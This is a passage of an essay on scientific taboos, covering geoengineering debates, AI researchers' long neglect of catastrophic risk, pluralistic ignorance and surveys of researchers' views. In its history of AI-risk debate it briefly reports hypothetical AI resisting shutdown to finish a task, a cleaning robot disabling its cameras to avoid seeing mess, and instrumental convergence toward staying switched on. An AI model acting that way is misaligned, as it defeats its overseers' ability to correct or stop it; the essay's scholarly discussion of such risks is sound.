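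Taken together, the experiments give scientists little reason to fear describing solar geoengineering honestly in public. They give more reason to worry about promotion, which scientists cannot prevent by staying quiet. Who delivers a message may matter even more than how it is worded. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) reports an experiment with 2,000 American voters, who trusted the message and supported the technology more when the message came from their own party. This had a larger effect than whether the message presented geoengineering as a complement to emission cuts, a substitute for them or a moral hazard. Experiments that show people a few paragraphs from a researcher therefore cannot show what would happen if a popular politician promoted the idea.

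### What surveys cannot show about governments

SRM360 concedes that studies of the public do not show how governments, companies or interest groups would react. This matters because voters do not set carbon taxes or decide whether to close a coal plant. A finance minister who hears of a cheap way to lower temperatures faces different temptations from a study volunteer with 30 pence to give away, and an oil company has far more to gain than either.

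Some researchers have used games to try to get closer to real behaviour than surveys do. Andrews and colleagues assigned people to play citizens or policymakers facing a climate disaster. The citizens did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering became available, but the policymakers somewhat expected them to. The climate scientists of the 1990s may have made the same mistake about the public. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, studied groups whose members had to cooperate to avoid damage and could also deploy a risky technology. Unlike surveys, such games include how players respond to what they expect others to do. A country that expects a neighbour to start geoengineering alone might cut its emissions to make this less likely, or might do less and let the neighbour deal with the warming. But the players are volunteers who don't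 have industries to protect or elections to win.

Economic models help explain why a government might cut emissions less. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) assumes that geoengineering begins once carbon dioxide passes a known level. If geoengineering is certain to continue, it lowers the carbon tax, helps fossil fuels at first and discourages research into clean energy and carbon removal. If it might stop suddenly, however, it encourages carbon-removal research. The model shows that having a fallback could lead even a rational government to cut emissions less, but it does not establish whether real governments would.

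Experience with other fallbacks is more worrying than the surveys. According to SRM360, opponents of strict emission cuts have promoted both adaptation and carbon removal as alternatives, and it expects some interest groups to do the same with solar geoengineering, although few have yet made the argument openly. Supporters of the old silence about geoengineering can fairly cite this record. But the United States avoided binding cuts in the 1990s and early 2000s while its official documents scarcely mentioned geoengineering, so its leaders evidently didn't need it as an excuse.

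## Fear for a field's standing: why AI researchers avoided catastrophic risk until the 2020s

Climate scientists who avoided geoengineering could say that they were protecting the planet. If AI researchers were holding back concerns about catastrophe, they were more likely to be protecting their field. Many of them saw no danger to discuss, although the first warnings predate the term "artificial intelligence".

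### The founders' warnings

In 1951 Alan Turing, who had laid the mathematical foundations of computing, said that a thinking machine might think better than people do. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his remark that this "new danger" is "certainly something which can give us anxiety". Being able to cut the power at strategic moments did not reassure Turing much, because he thought that people would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

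I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines might overtake people if a capable enough machine could design a better one, leading to an "explosion" of progress. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that this might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

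Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave the most detailed warning. He had resolved to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new technology, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017). *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, argued that machines can act too fast for people to correct them. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner realized that production should have stopped. People therefore had to make sure, before starting such a machine, that its instructions matched what they really wanted. Wiener also rejected the idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, noting that IBM's checkers program could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

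Four months later Arthur Samuel, who had written that program, defended the idea in the same journal. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have come from the programmer (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's bottle factory doesn't need one to ruin its owner, because it does so by following instructions.

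The popular press took an interest too. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) described the same fear to *Fortune* readers. The subject was discussed openly in the 1960s, but AI researchers did little with it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later complained in *Technological Singularity* that even Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea.

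### Failed predictions

AI researchers soon discredited the subject of human-level AI by promising it too early. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts on behalf of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978.

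In 1966 an official committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI, after which the British government stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. Muehlhauser found that from about then, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the medium term. A collection of published forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, though it may be missing some.

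In 1976 the AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote that the field had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984 he opened a panel at which senior researchers warned of an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest after inflated hopes. McDermott said the field should prevent one by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". This came close to an explicit rule against hype. The rule concerned promises rather than dangers, but it also discouraged warnings that machines would outthink people, because any such warning predicts that machines will be able to.

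The embarrassment came too late to explain why the field ignored Wiener and Good in the 1960s, when its leaders still expected quick success. It also faded for a while in the 1980s, when companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, such as configuring computer orders. But these programs gave their makers little reason to think about machines taking over.

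### Bad company

In the meantime, the warnings came mainly from novelists, film-makers and futurists. Selman recalls in *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from around 2014, that warnings came from outside AI and struck researchers as too alarmist. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, says that around 2007 most people asked the blogger to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed the warning.

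Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the prospect of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006, but he introduced the subject "at the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". Bostrom uses the term "signaling hazard" for situations like this, in which able researchers avoid a subject because it attracts cranks.

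But not everyone who mentioned science fiction was worried about their reputation. A researcher who first hears a claim in a film and then finds no experiment or working system to support it has a fair reason to give it low priority. The association with science fiction still explains why researchers could dismiss the claim without reading the arguments for it.

### Money and regulation

There is less evidence that researchers feared for their funding, but this fear most resembles a taboo because it is unrelated to whether a paper is right. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) discusses an earlier paper on how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI. He reports that some senior researchers contacted its authors because they worried about how it might affect the development and funding of AI research.

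Yampolskiy also lists "Keep it Quiet" among the arguments he has encountered, which holds that public discussion of the risk could lose the field its grants, bring in regulation or start another AI winter. He quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, on listeners who accept that the problems are real but think "it's best not to mention them at all". Yampolskiy's list of further objections includes the fear that important AI researchers would retaliate.

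Yampolskiy does not name the senior researchers, and the paper came out anyway. He is also committed to one side of the dispute and compares his opponents to climate change deniers. He relays a proposal to "create reputation costs" for people who spread misinformation about superintelligence, which could make his opponents' views taboo.

The fear was understandable among researchers who remembered the Lighthill report, but for a long time nothing happened to confirm it. Slate Star Codex pointed out that sceptics kept arguing against bans on AI research, though in 2015 the leading advocates of AI safety opposed such bans too. By then, talk of risk was bringing in money, including $10 million that Elon Musk gave that year for AI safety research.

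### Disbelief

Most AI researchers who said nothing about catastrophe probably did not expect one. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), explained his former view in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), after he had changed his mind. He had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He also expected future AI to work quite differently from those systems, which made it hard to see how anyone could design safeguards for it yet.

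Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about catastrophic risk from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison assumes that people will have time to solve the problem once it arrives. Yampolskiy replies that working out how to make such systems safe may take even longer than building them. But researchers who think the danger is a century away and can't yet be studied have good reason to work on something else.

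Others doubted that there would be any danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, argued that people want power because evolution gave them that drive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. He said engineers would have to be both extremely talented and extremely careless to make a robot that would destroy everything in its path to fetch a coffee. The usual reply is that a robot could resist being switched off without wanting power, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Both sides were arguing about how machines would behave, and LeCun was not trying to stop anyone from discussing the risk.

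Of the roughly 35 objections that Yampolskiy classifies, only "Keep it Quiet" is a reason not to talk about the risk. Nearly all the others are reasons to think the risk unreal, remote, unimportant or impossible to reduce. This count does not prove that the sceptics were sincere, because people can give respectable reasons that are not their real ones, as the ethics boards in section one did. A better test is whether their views followed the evidence. By Selman's account, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds by about 2014 and saw human-level AI approaching, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. That suggests that many of them had been sincere in their earlier doubts.

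Bengio also attributes his own disbelief to the wish to think that one's work does good. People will find comfort in reassuring arguments, he writes, before they accept that their work could be greatly destructive. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". He told Time that people hold inconsistent beliefs partly to avoid losing face and to fit into groups.

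Bengio is explaining his own mistake after changing his mind, and people who still reject the risk can fairly say that his account does not describe them. It is credible about Bengio himself, because he admits that he knew the argument for several years before he acted on it. But he does not describe a taboo, because a person can avoid an uncomfortable thought without colleagues enforcing silence, and can deny the danger in good faith.

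Disbelief and silence also reinforced each other. Bengio told Garrison Lovely that a person has to read about the risks to start understanding them (*Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Obsolete). When few respected researchers wrote about the subject, their colleagues had little reason to read about it, so their initial disbelief persisted.

### Inside the Montreal laboratory

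David Krueger joined Bengio's lab as a master's student in 2013, largely because he was worried that AI would cause human extinction. He thought he might find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, or that they looked forward to AI replacing humanity. In 2026 he recalled that most of them hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after people built superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

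The argument became more serious after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the worries the book had inspired. He then sent the broadcast to the lab's mailing list, along with an article criticizing an open letter on AI safety. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger recalls that Bengio, in conversation, blamed the concern on too much science fiction and argued that whales have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. Almost everyone Krueger talked to in those years mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

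Russell was a leading AI researcher who had been speaking publicly about the risk since 2013, but Krueger says that people in deep learning dismissed him as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the approaches that came before machine learning. Deep learning had itself been out of favour for years. In 2009 a professor told Krueger that the conventional wisdom was that neural networks didn't work. They began to succeed in 2012, so researchers who had waited a long time for that success were now hearing that it might be disastrous.

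Krueger has campaigned on AI risk ever since, and he may remember the mockery better than the indifference. The email thread is stronger evidence than his memories of conversations, and it does not show that the subject was forbidden. Bengio, a famous supervisor, argued at length with Krueger, a master's student who then stayed on for a doctorate with one of Bengio's colleagues. Bengio told Obsolete that he hadn't paid much attention to Krueger's concerns, which is a little hard to reconcile with 11 emails. He also said that the risk "was not a subject" in the machine learning community. Krueger's labmates seem to have thought him odd for raising it, but there is no sign that they were hiding worries of their own.

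### How the subject became half respectable

The field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had already examined the question. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI announced that the panel would address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Ng. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a site chosen partly to recall the biologists' meeting of 1975.

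*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel's members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that had studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, although no one had yet done the research that might have justified this reassurance. The group also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", since technical work would help show how likely one was.

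Even so, the panel helped open the subject to discussion. Members presented its deliberations in a public session at a major AI conference that July, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009). They did not all agree. David McAllester, who chaired the discussion of long-term control, thought that machines would eventually learn to improve themselves, and a newspaper quoted him calling this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces that much longer project back to the panel.

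Outsiders then forced a wider debate. In April 2014 Russell joined the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark in an article arguing that the long-term effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all. Bostrom's book followed a few months later. Krueger thinks researchers engaged with it only because the press coverage annoyed them and they felt they had to defend themselves.

Some AI researchers answered a claim that Bostrom had not made. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had served on the AAAI panel, argued that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and that Bostrom's case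 did not depend on its arriving soon. They also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Etzioni apologized only for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter that Bengio's laboratory argued about. The letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind were among those who signed. The research agenda published with it mentioned that a system might avoid being shut down in order to finish its task, but listed this among more ordinary problems. Krueger complained at the time that the agenda conveyed no urgency, and guessed that this was deliberate, to win wider support.

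In 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley went further in this direction with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They used the example of a cleaning robot whose designers must keep it from knocking over a vase to finish sooner, or from switching off its cameras so that it no longer sees any mess. As in Wiener's bottle factory, the machine does what its instructions reward rather than what its owner wants. The researchers wrote that people could discuss such accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, which could lead to needless speculation.

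Machine learning researchers could run experiments on problems like these, so they could work on safety without embarrassment. But they could now also write a paper on AI safety that left out the possibility that had worried Wiener and Good. Krueger noticed the change at conferences. When he said he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, people mocked him less openly than before. They said it was cool, told him about their own research and showed little interest in whether he was right.

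### How much of this was a taboo

The penalties for raising the subject were mild. Colleagues ridiculed Krueger and compared Bostrom to Trump, and the paper about malevolent AI apparently drew pressure from a few of them. None of these accounts includes a lost job or a refused grant. A Slate Star Codex post listed ten living researchers, most of them current or former professors, who had said publicly that superhuman AI might come within decades or pose extreme risks. But the blogger chose only the most prestigious people, so the list would leave out anyone whose career had suffered. Not all ten were warning of danger, either. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs.

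Some evidence suggests that researchers' private views differed from their public ones. Russell wrote that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Davison's nervous aside fits this. But Russell was trying to win colleagues over and had reason to report that he was succeeding, and Krueger mostly found an absence of views in Montreal. Surveys are better suited to measuring how many researchers misjudged each other.

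Researchers sometimes answered the argument. Samuel disputed Wiener's assumptions within months, and the AAAI panel reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion. In the decades between, the field mostly ignored the subject, but its neglect of Wiener and Good may reflect a general habit of ignoring critics from outside the field. Muehlhauser notes that AI researchers also hardly responded to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that their methods would achieve much less than they hoped.

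Interest grew after 2014, but this does not show that researchers had been holding back, because deep learning was advancing quickly at the same time and Musk had provided funding. The growth was also small. In autumn 2023, Bengio guessed that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to extinction risk had risen from 0.1 percent to perhaps 5 percent, and much of that rise followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

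The 1960s therefore do not meet the tests for a taboo, because the founders' warnings met open disagreement and then indifference. From the mid-1970s, to protect the field's credibility, senior researchers upheld something like a taboo on forecasting human-level AI, which unintentionally covered warnings of catastrophe too. The strongest evidence of a taboo on the warnings themselves comes from machine learning between about 2007 and 2016, when people who raised the risk expected ridicule and often got it. Even then, any taboo probably silenced only a minority, since most researchers did not have such concerns.

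## Misjudging what colleagues think: pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification

David Krueger's labmates in Montreal seem to have meant it when they dismissed the danger of AI. But a group can also keep quiet about an opinion that most of its members hold, if each of them thinks the others reject it. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, meaning that most members misjudge what most of the others think. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) cites white Americans in the 1960s, who overestimated other white Americans' support for racial segregation.

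The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" for an individual's act of publicly stating a view they don't privately hold, because of social pressure. For example, a chemist falsifies a preference by telling a grants panel to reject a controversial project they privately admire, because they want to avoid a quarrel. If the chemist says nothing, they are only self-censoring, though the panel may still wrongly conclude that they oppose the project.

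People can disguise their views without misleading their colleagues. In 2003 the US House of Representatives rejected an amendment that would have withdrawn funding from several grants for research on sexual behaviour. The National Institutes of Health then reviewed more than 200 grants, most of them on behaviour that affects the spread of HIV, and defended every one. Joanna Kempner, who also led the "forbidden knowledge" interviews, interviewed 30 of the 162 lead researchers and sent them all a survey. About half of the 82 who replied said they now kept potentially controversial words out of their grant applications. They were disguising their interests from politicians, but other HIV researchers presumably knew what they were studying.

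A group can also misjudge its members' views when nobody is hiding them. If three people in a department of thirty praise a new method at every meeting and the rest never mention it, a newcomer may think the whole department likes it. The other 27 may be quiet because nobody asked them what they think, rather than because they are afraid to disagree.

### Students and alcohol

The classic evidence comes from a 1993 paper by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller on attitudes to drinking at Princeton University. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds well-known experiments to test how well AI can simulate the participants, describes three of their studies. In one, 132 undergraduates rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Another, with 242 students, added a question about friends and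 varied whether students rated themselves or other people first, to check whether the order of the questions was producing the result.

In both studies, students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking than they believed others were. If the samples were representative, the two ratings should have matched on average, so students must have been wrong about themselves or others. They may have exaggerated their own unease to sound responsible, but they could also easily have misjudged their peers, because they see each other drinking and cannot see each other's doubts. Scientists are in a similar position, since they can read the papers their colleagues publish but not the ones they decided against writing.

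Prentice and Miller asked 94 students about a ban on beer kegs, and again found that students misjudged how far their own opinion differed from everyone else's. Those who thought their opinion differed from other students' were less willing to act on it and felt more alienated from the university.

Pluralistic ignorance can also remove the private opinions it conceals. When Prentice and Miller questioned students again in December, the men had tended to shift their attitudes towards the heavy-drinking norm they perceived, but the women had mostly kept their private views and felt alienated. If scientists adapt as the men did, a survey taken after a long silence may find no hidden opinion, even if there was one at the start.

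Telling people about the mistake seems to help. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) assigned new students to discuss either how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking or how individuals make decisions when alcohol is available. Four to six months later, the students who had learned about the misjudgment reported drinking less than the others. These were self-reports, so some students may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

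### How one voice can start a cascade

Kuran explained why silence can last for years and then end suddenly. In his model, people who hide an opinion feel the discomfort of not saying what they believe, while people who speak face a social penalty. That penalty shrinks as more people speak, because critics have more targets and each speaker has more allies. A person speaks when the discomfort of silence exceeds the penalty.

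Suppose the penalty for speaking is 10 units for a lone speaker and falls by 1 for each colleague who has already spoken. A scientist who finds silence as bad as a penalty of 7.5 units will stay quiet until three others have spoken, when the penalty is 7, and so has a threshold of 3. Someone who cares more about the subject, or less about colleagues' opinions, has a lower threshold.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on the exact distribution of thresholds, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a riot, but it works equally well for speech. If 100 scientists have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the one with threshold 0 speaks without encouragement. That prompts the scientist with threshold 1 to speak, and those two prompt the scientist with threshold 2, until eventually all 100 speak.

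If one scientist's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first scientist still speaks, but nobody else will speak after hearing only one voice, so the other 99 stay silent. The two groups are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, but an observer would probably conclude that the first was full of dissenters and the second had a single crank.

Finally, if the thresholds stay the same but the first speaker counts as two voices, both scientists with a threshold of 2 speak, which makes four voices. That is enough for those with thresholds of 3 and 4, and the cascade continues through all 100 scientists. A legitimizer, whose standing makes a subject respectable, could have this effect without changing anyone's opinion of the subject.

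Kuran used the model to explain why the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of their opponents. Each person knew roughly what it would take to make them protest, but not what it would take for everyone else.

In the model, a sudden outbreak of speech need not mean that a majority held the view all along. The scientist with threshold 99 speaks only after everyone else has, and may be giving in to pressure from the new majority. People who falsified their views in one direction can start falsifying them in the other. New evidence can also end a silence by changing what people believe, so that fewer of them have to overcome any fear.

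The example also assumes that everyone can hear everyone else. Scientists mostly pay attention to their own specialty, so a paper that breaks the taboo might start a cascade among climate modellers that never reaches oceanographers. And since nobody can measure thresholds in advance, researchers can fit the model afterwards to almost any history of silence and speech. To find out whether members of a particular group misjudged one another's views, researchers have to ask them both what they think and what they believe the others think.

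### Self-censorship among scientists

In most studies of scientists, respondents report only on themselves. The interviews by Kempner and colleagues, for example, show that scientists expect disapproval, but not whether that expectation is accurate.

Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, came closer to testing this. They interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions psychologists considered taboo and chose ten, most of them about sex, race or bias. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors at 133 universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least part of it. For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who thought the claim was true were more reluctant to share their views. For the tenth, that academia discriminates against Black people, those who thought the claim was false were more reluctant.

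Tenured and untenured professors reported censoring themselves about equally, averaging 40.0 and 40.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Tenure makes professors hard to fire, but it does not stop colleagues from shunning them, which the professors feared much more than being fired.

The professors also rated how strongly they would support various actions against a scholar who proposed a genetic or evolutionary explanation for racial or gender differences in success, the kind of claim the interviewees had called most taboo. The table compares the average risk the professors felt in sharing their own views with their average support for imposing a similar penalty on that scholar.

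| Penalty | Risk felt (0 to 100) | Support for it (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or shaming on social media | 64.5 | 11.0 |
| Ostracism | 54.8 | 14.6 |
| Insulting labels | 53.3 | 10.2 |
| Losing one's job | 17.6 | 6.5 |

Professors fear punishments that hardly any of them want to impose. This gap between the columns is consistent with pluralistic ignorance, but it does not measure a mistake, because the risk of punishment depends on more than how many colleagues support it. A few determined colleagues can make someone's life unpleasant, and students or strangers can join in on social media. Clark and colleagues did not ask the professors to guess how many of their peers supported each punishment, and they say the fear may come from false beliefs about that number or from an accurate view of a small, punitive minority. Only about one in ten of the professors they invited took part,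 and people who want to punish colleagues may not admit it.

Other surveys suggest that the minority who favor punishing peers is not always small. In the national faculty survey that Clark and colleagues summarize in their 2023 paper on censorship, between 6 and 36 percent supported milder penalties, such as condemnation or an investigation, for peers who made controversial claims. A quarter said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications.

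In their 2023 paper, Clark and colleagues mainly argue that scientists often censor each other out of concern for other people, which suggests another way scientists could misjudge their colleagues. Mentors and department heads sometimes warn younger researchers that a subject could ruin their careers. Clark and colleagues call this "benevolent censorship" when the aim is to protect the researcher. The mentor may think the subject well worth studying, but the student hears one more senior person advising against it. If the student then passes the warning on, many people in a field can end up discouraging a subject even though few of them object to studying it.

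Concern for others can also lead scientists to support censorship without falsifying their preferences. In a 1948 survey of clinical and abnormal psychologists, 17 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women wanted Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour censored, some because they thought it was corrupting the young.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct test. In May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, it surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then estimated what percentage of their colleagues would agree. One reason for the survey was that a young researcher may avoid an important topic because they mistakenly believe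 the field does not value it.

The survey results cover 327 active researchers, about 5 percent of those who qualified by having at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and more than a third of the respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

Thirty-six percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a less extreme comparison, so the figure may understate how many were seriously worried. On the other hand, someone who puts the chance at 1 percent might still call it plausible.

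Fifty-eight percent of respondents agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI), along with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. AGI roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though the survey left the definition to respondents. Fifty-seven percent agreed that recent progress was a significant step towards AGI. Respondents guessed that their colleagues were split in much the same way, so they knew roughly how controversial AGI was.

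They were much worse at guessing their colleagues' opinion of scaling, the practice of training similar systems with more data and computing power. On average, respondents guessed that 47 percent would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, given the resources that might exist this century. Only 17 percent agreed, which made this the largest error in the survey. Respondents chose their guesses from bands 20 percentage points wide, so a difference of a few points would mean little, but a gap of 30 is hard to dismiss.

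The survey offers no evidence that researchers were afraid to voice doubts about scaling. Scaling's supporters had impressive new models to talk about, and Michael and colleagues concluded that popular discussion of those models might not reflect what the field believed. The error therefore seems to be pluralistic ignorance without preference falsification. More confident respondents were not more accurate. Across the whole survey, those who were completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, and those who were only slightly confident by 18.5.

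### Why later surveys seem to disagree

*What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey published by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues in March 2026, seems to show far less concern about catastrophe. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent of the written answers mentioned existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

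The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so their results don't show a fall from 36 percent to 3 percent. A researcher could have thought catastrophe plausible, and so agreed with the 2022 statement, but worried more about jobs and given that answer in 2024. Respondents in 2022 were also given a statement that mentioned catastrophe, while those in 2024 had to raise the idea themselves. The 2024 sample covered far more than language research, including scientists who only use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it.

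The result also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They put worries about whether AI will do what people want in a separate category, "alignment and control" (4.0 percent). Three more categories cover advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding these four to the 3.4 percent gives 12 percent, slightly more than malicious use. That total overstates concern about catastrophe, since one answer could count in several categories and some were vague. But 3.4 percent is too low, since a fear that terrorists will use AI to design a weapon would probably have counted as malicious use.

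In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey, which received responses from 2,778 AI researchers. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean was higher because some researchers gave very high numbers.

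Some researchers objected to the question itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk, and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. AI Impacts has received money from organizations concerned about that risk. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

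In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and that the median answer to the extinction question was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the version. The median was also 5 percent among researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result cannot have come only from people already committed to worrying about the risk. Who responds matters because people who seek out the subject can give very different answers. Before a public event about it at Harvard, the audience put the risk at 50.5 percent on average.

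AI Impacts also points to its higher response rate, 15 percent against 4 percent for the later survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues report their rate as 7.6 percent, which is the share of invited people who started the survey. About 4 percent gave answers that the researchers used.

The three surveys could all describe the same people. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably call a catastrophe plausible and still name a more immediate problem as their main worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) shows how far answers can shift with the wording even within one survey. Among 111 AI experts, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

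### Was there a hidden majority?

In nuclear physics and the bird flu dispute, the people deciding what to publish had little need to guess each other's opinions. Fermi told Szilard directly that he was wrong, and the biosecurity board took a vote.

Recollections of corridor conversations at conferences in the 1990s suggest that some climate scientists were more interested in geoengineering than they admitted in print. We can't tell from these recollections whether those scientists were a majority. The rush of papers after 2006 looks like a cascade, but many of the later authors may have had no opinion about geoengineering until other scientists gave them a reason to form one.

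There is no sign that most psychology professors secretly accept the taboo conclusions. For six of the ten conclusions, their average confidence was within 10 points of the midpoint between certainly false and certainly true, and for two others it was well below the midpoint. If there is a hidden majority, it is the professors who oppose punishing colleagues for such claims. On average, professors felt considerable contempt for peers who campaign to retract papers on moral grounds. It is still unknown whether they realize how many others feel the same way.

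In AI, a large minority considered a catastrophe plausible in 2022. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, is better evidence of a hidden opinion. It took place at about the time Krueger's colleagues were mocking him, and the median researcher already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. So the typical researcher, when asked in private, did not treat the idea as absurd.

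But survey answers don't necessarily reveal hidden beliefs, because many respondents had hardly thought about the subject before. Field found that 63 percent of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Those least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. Most AI researchers in those years were probably not hiding a fear of catastrophe, but more of them would have accepted the risk as a reasonable subject for discussion than the mockery suggested.

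## Silence through political association: the COVID-19 laboratory-origin hypothesis in 2020

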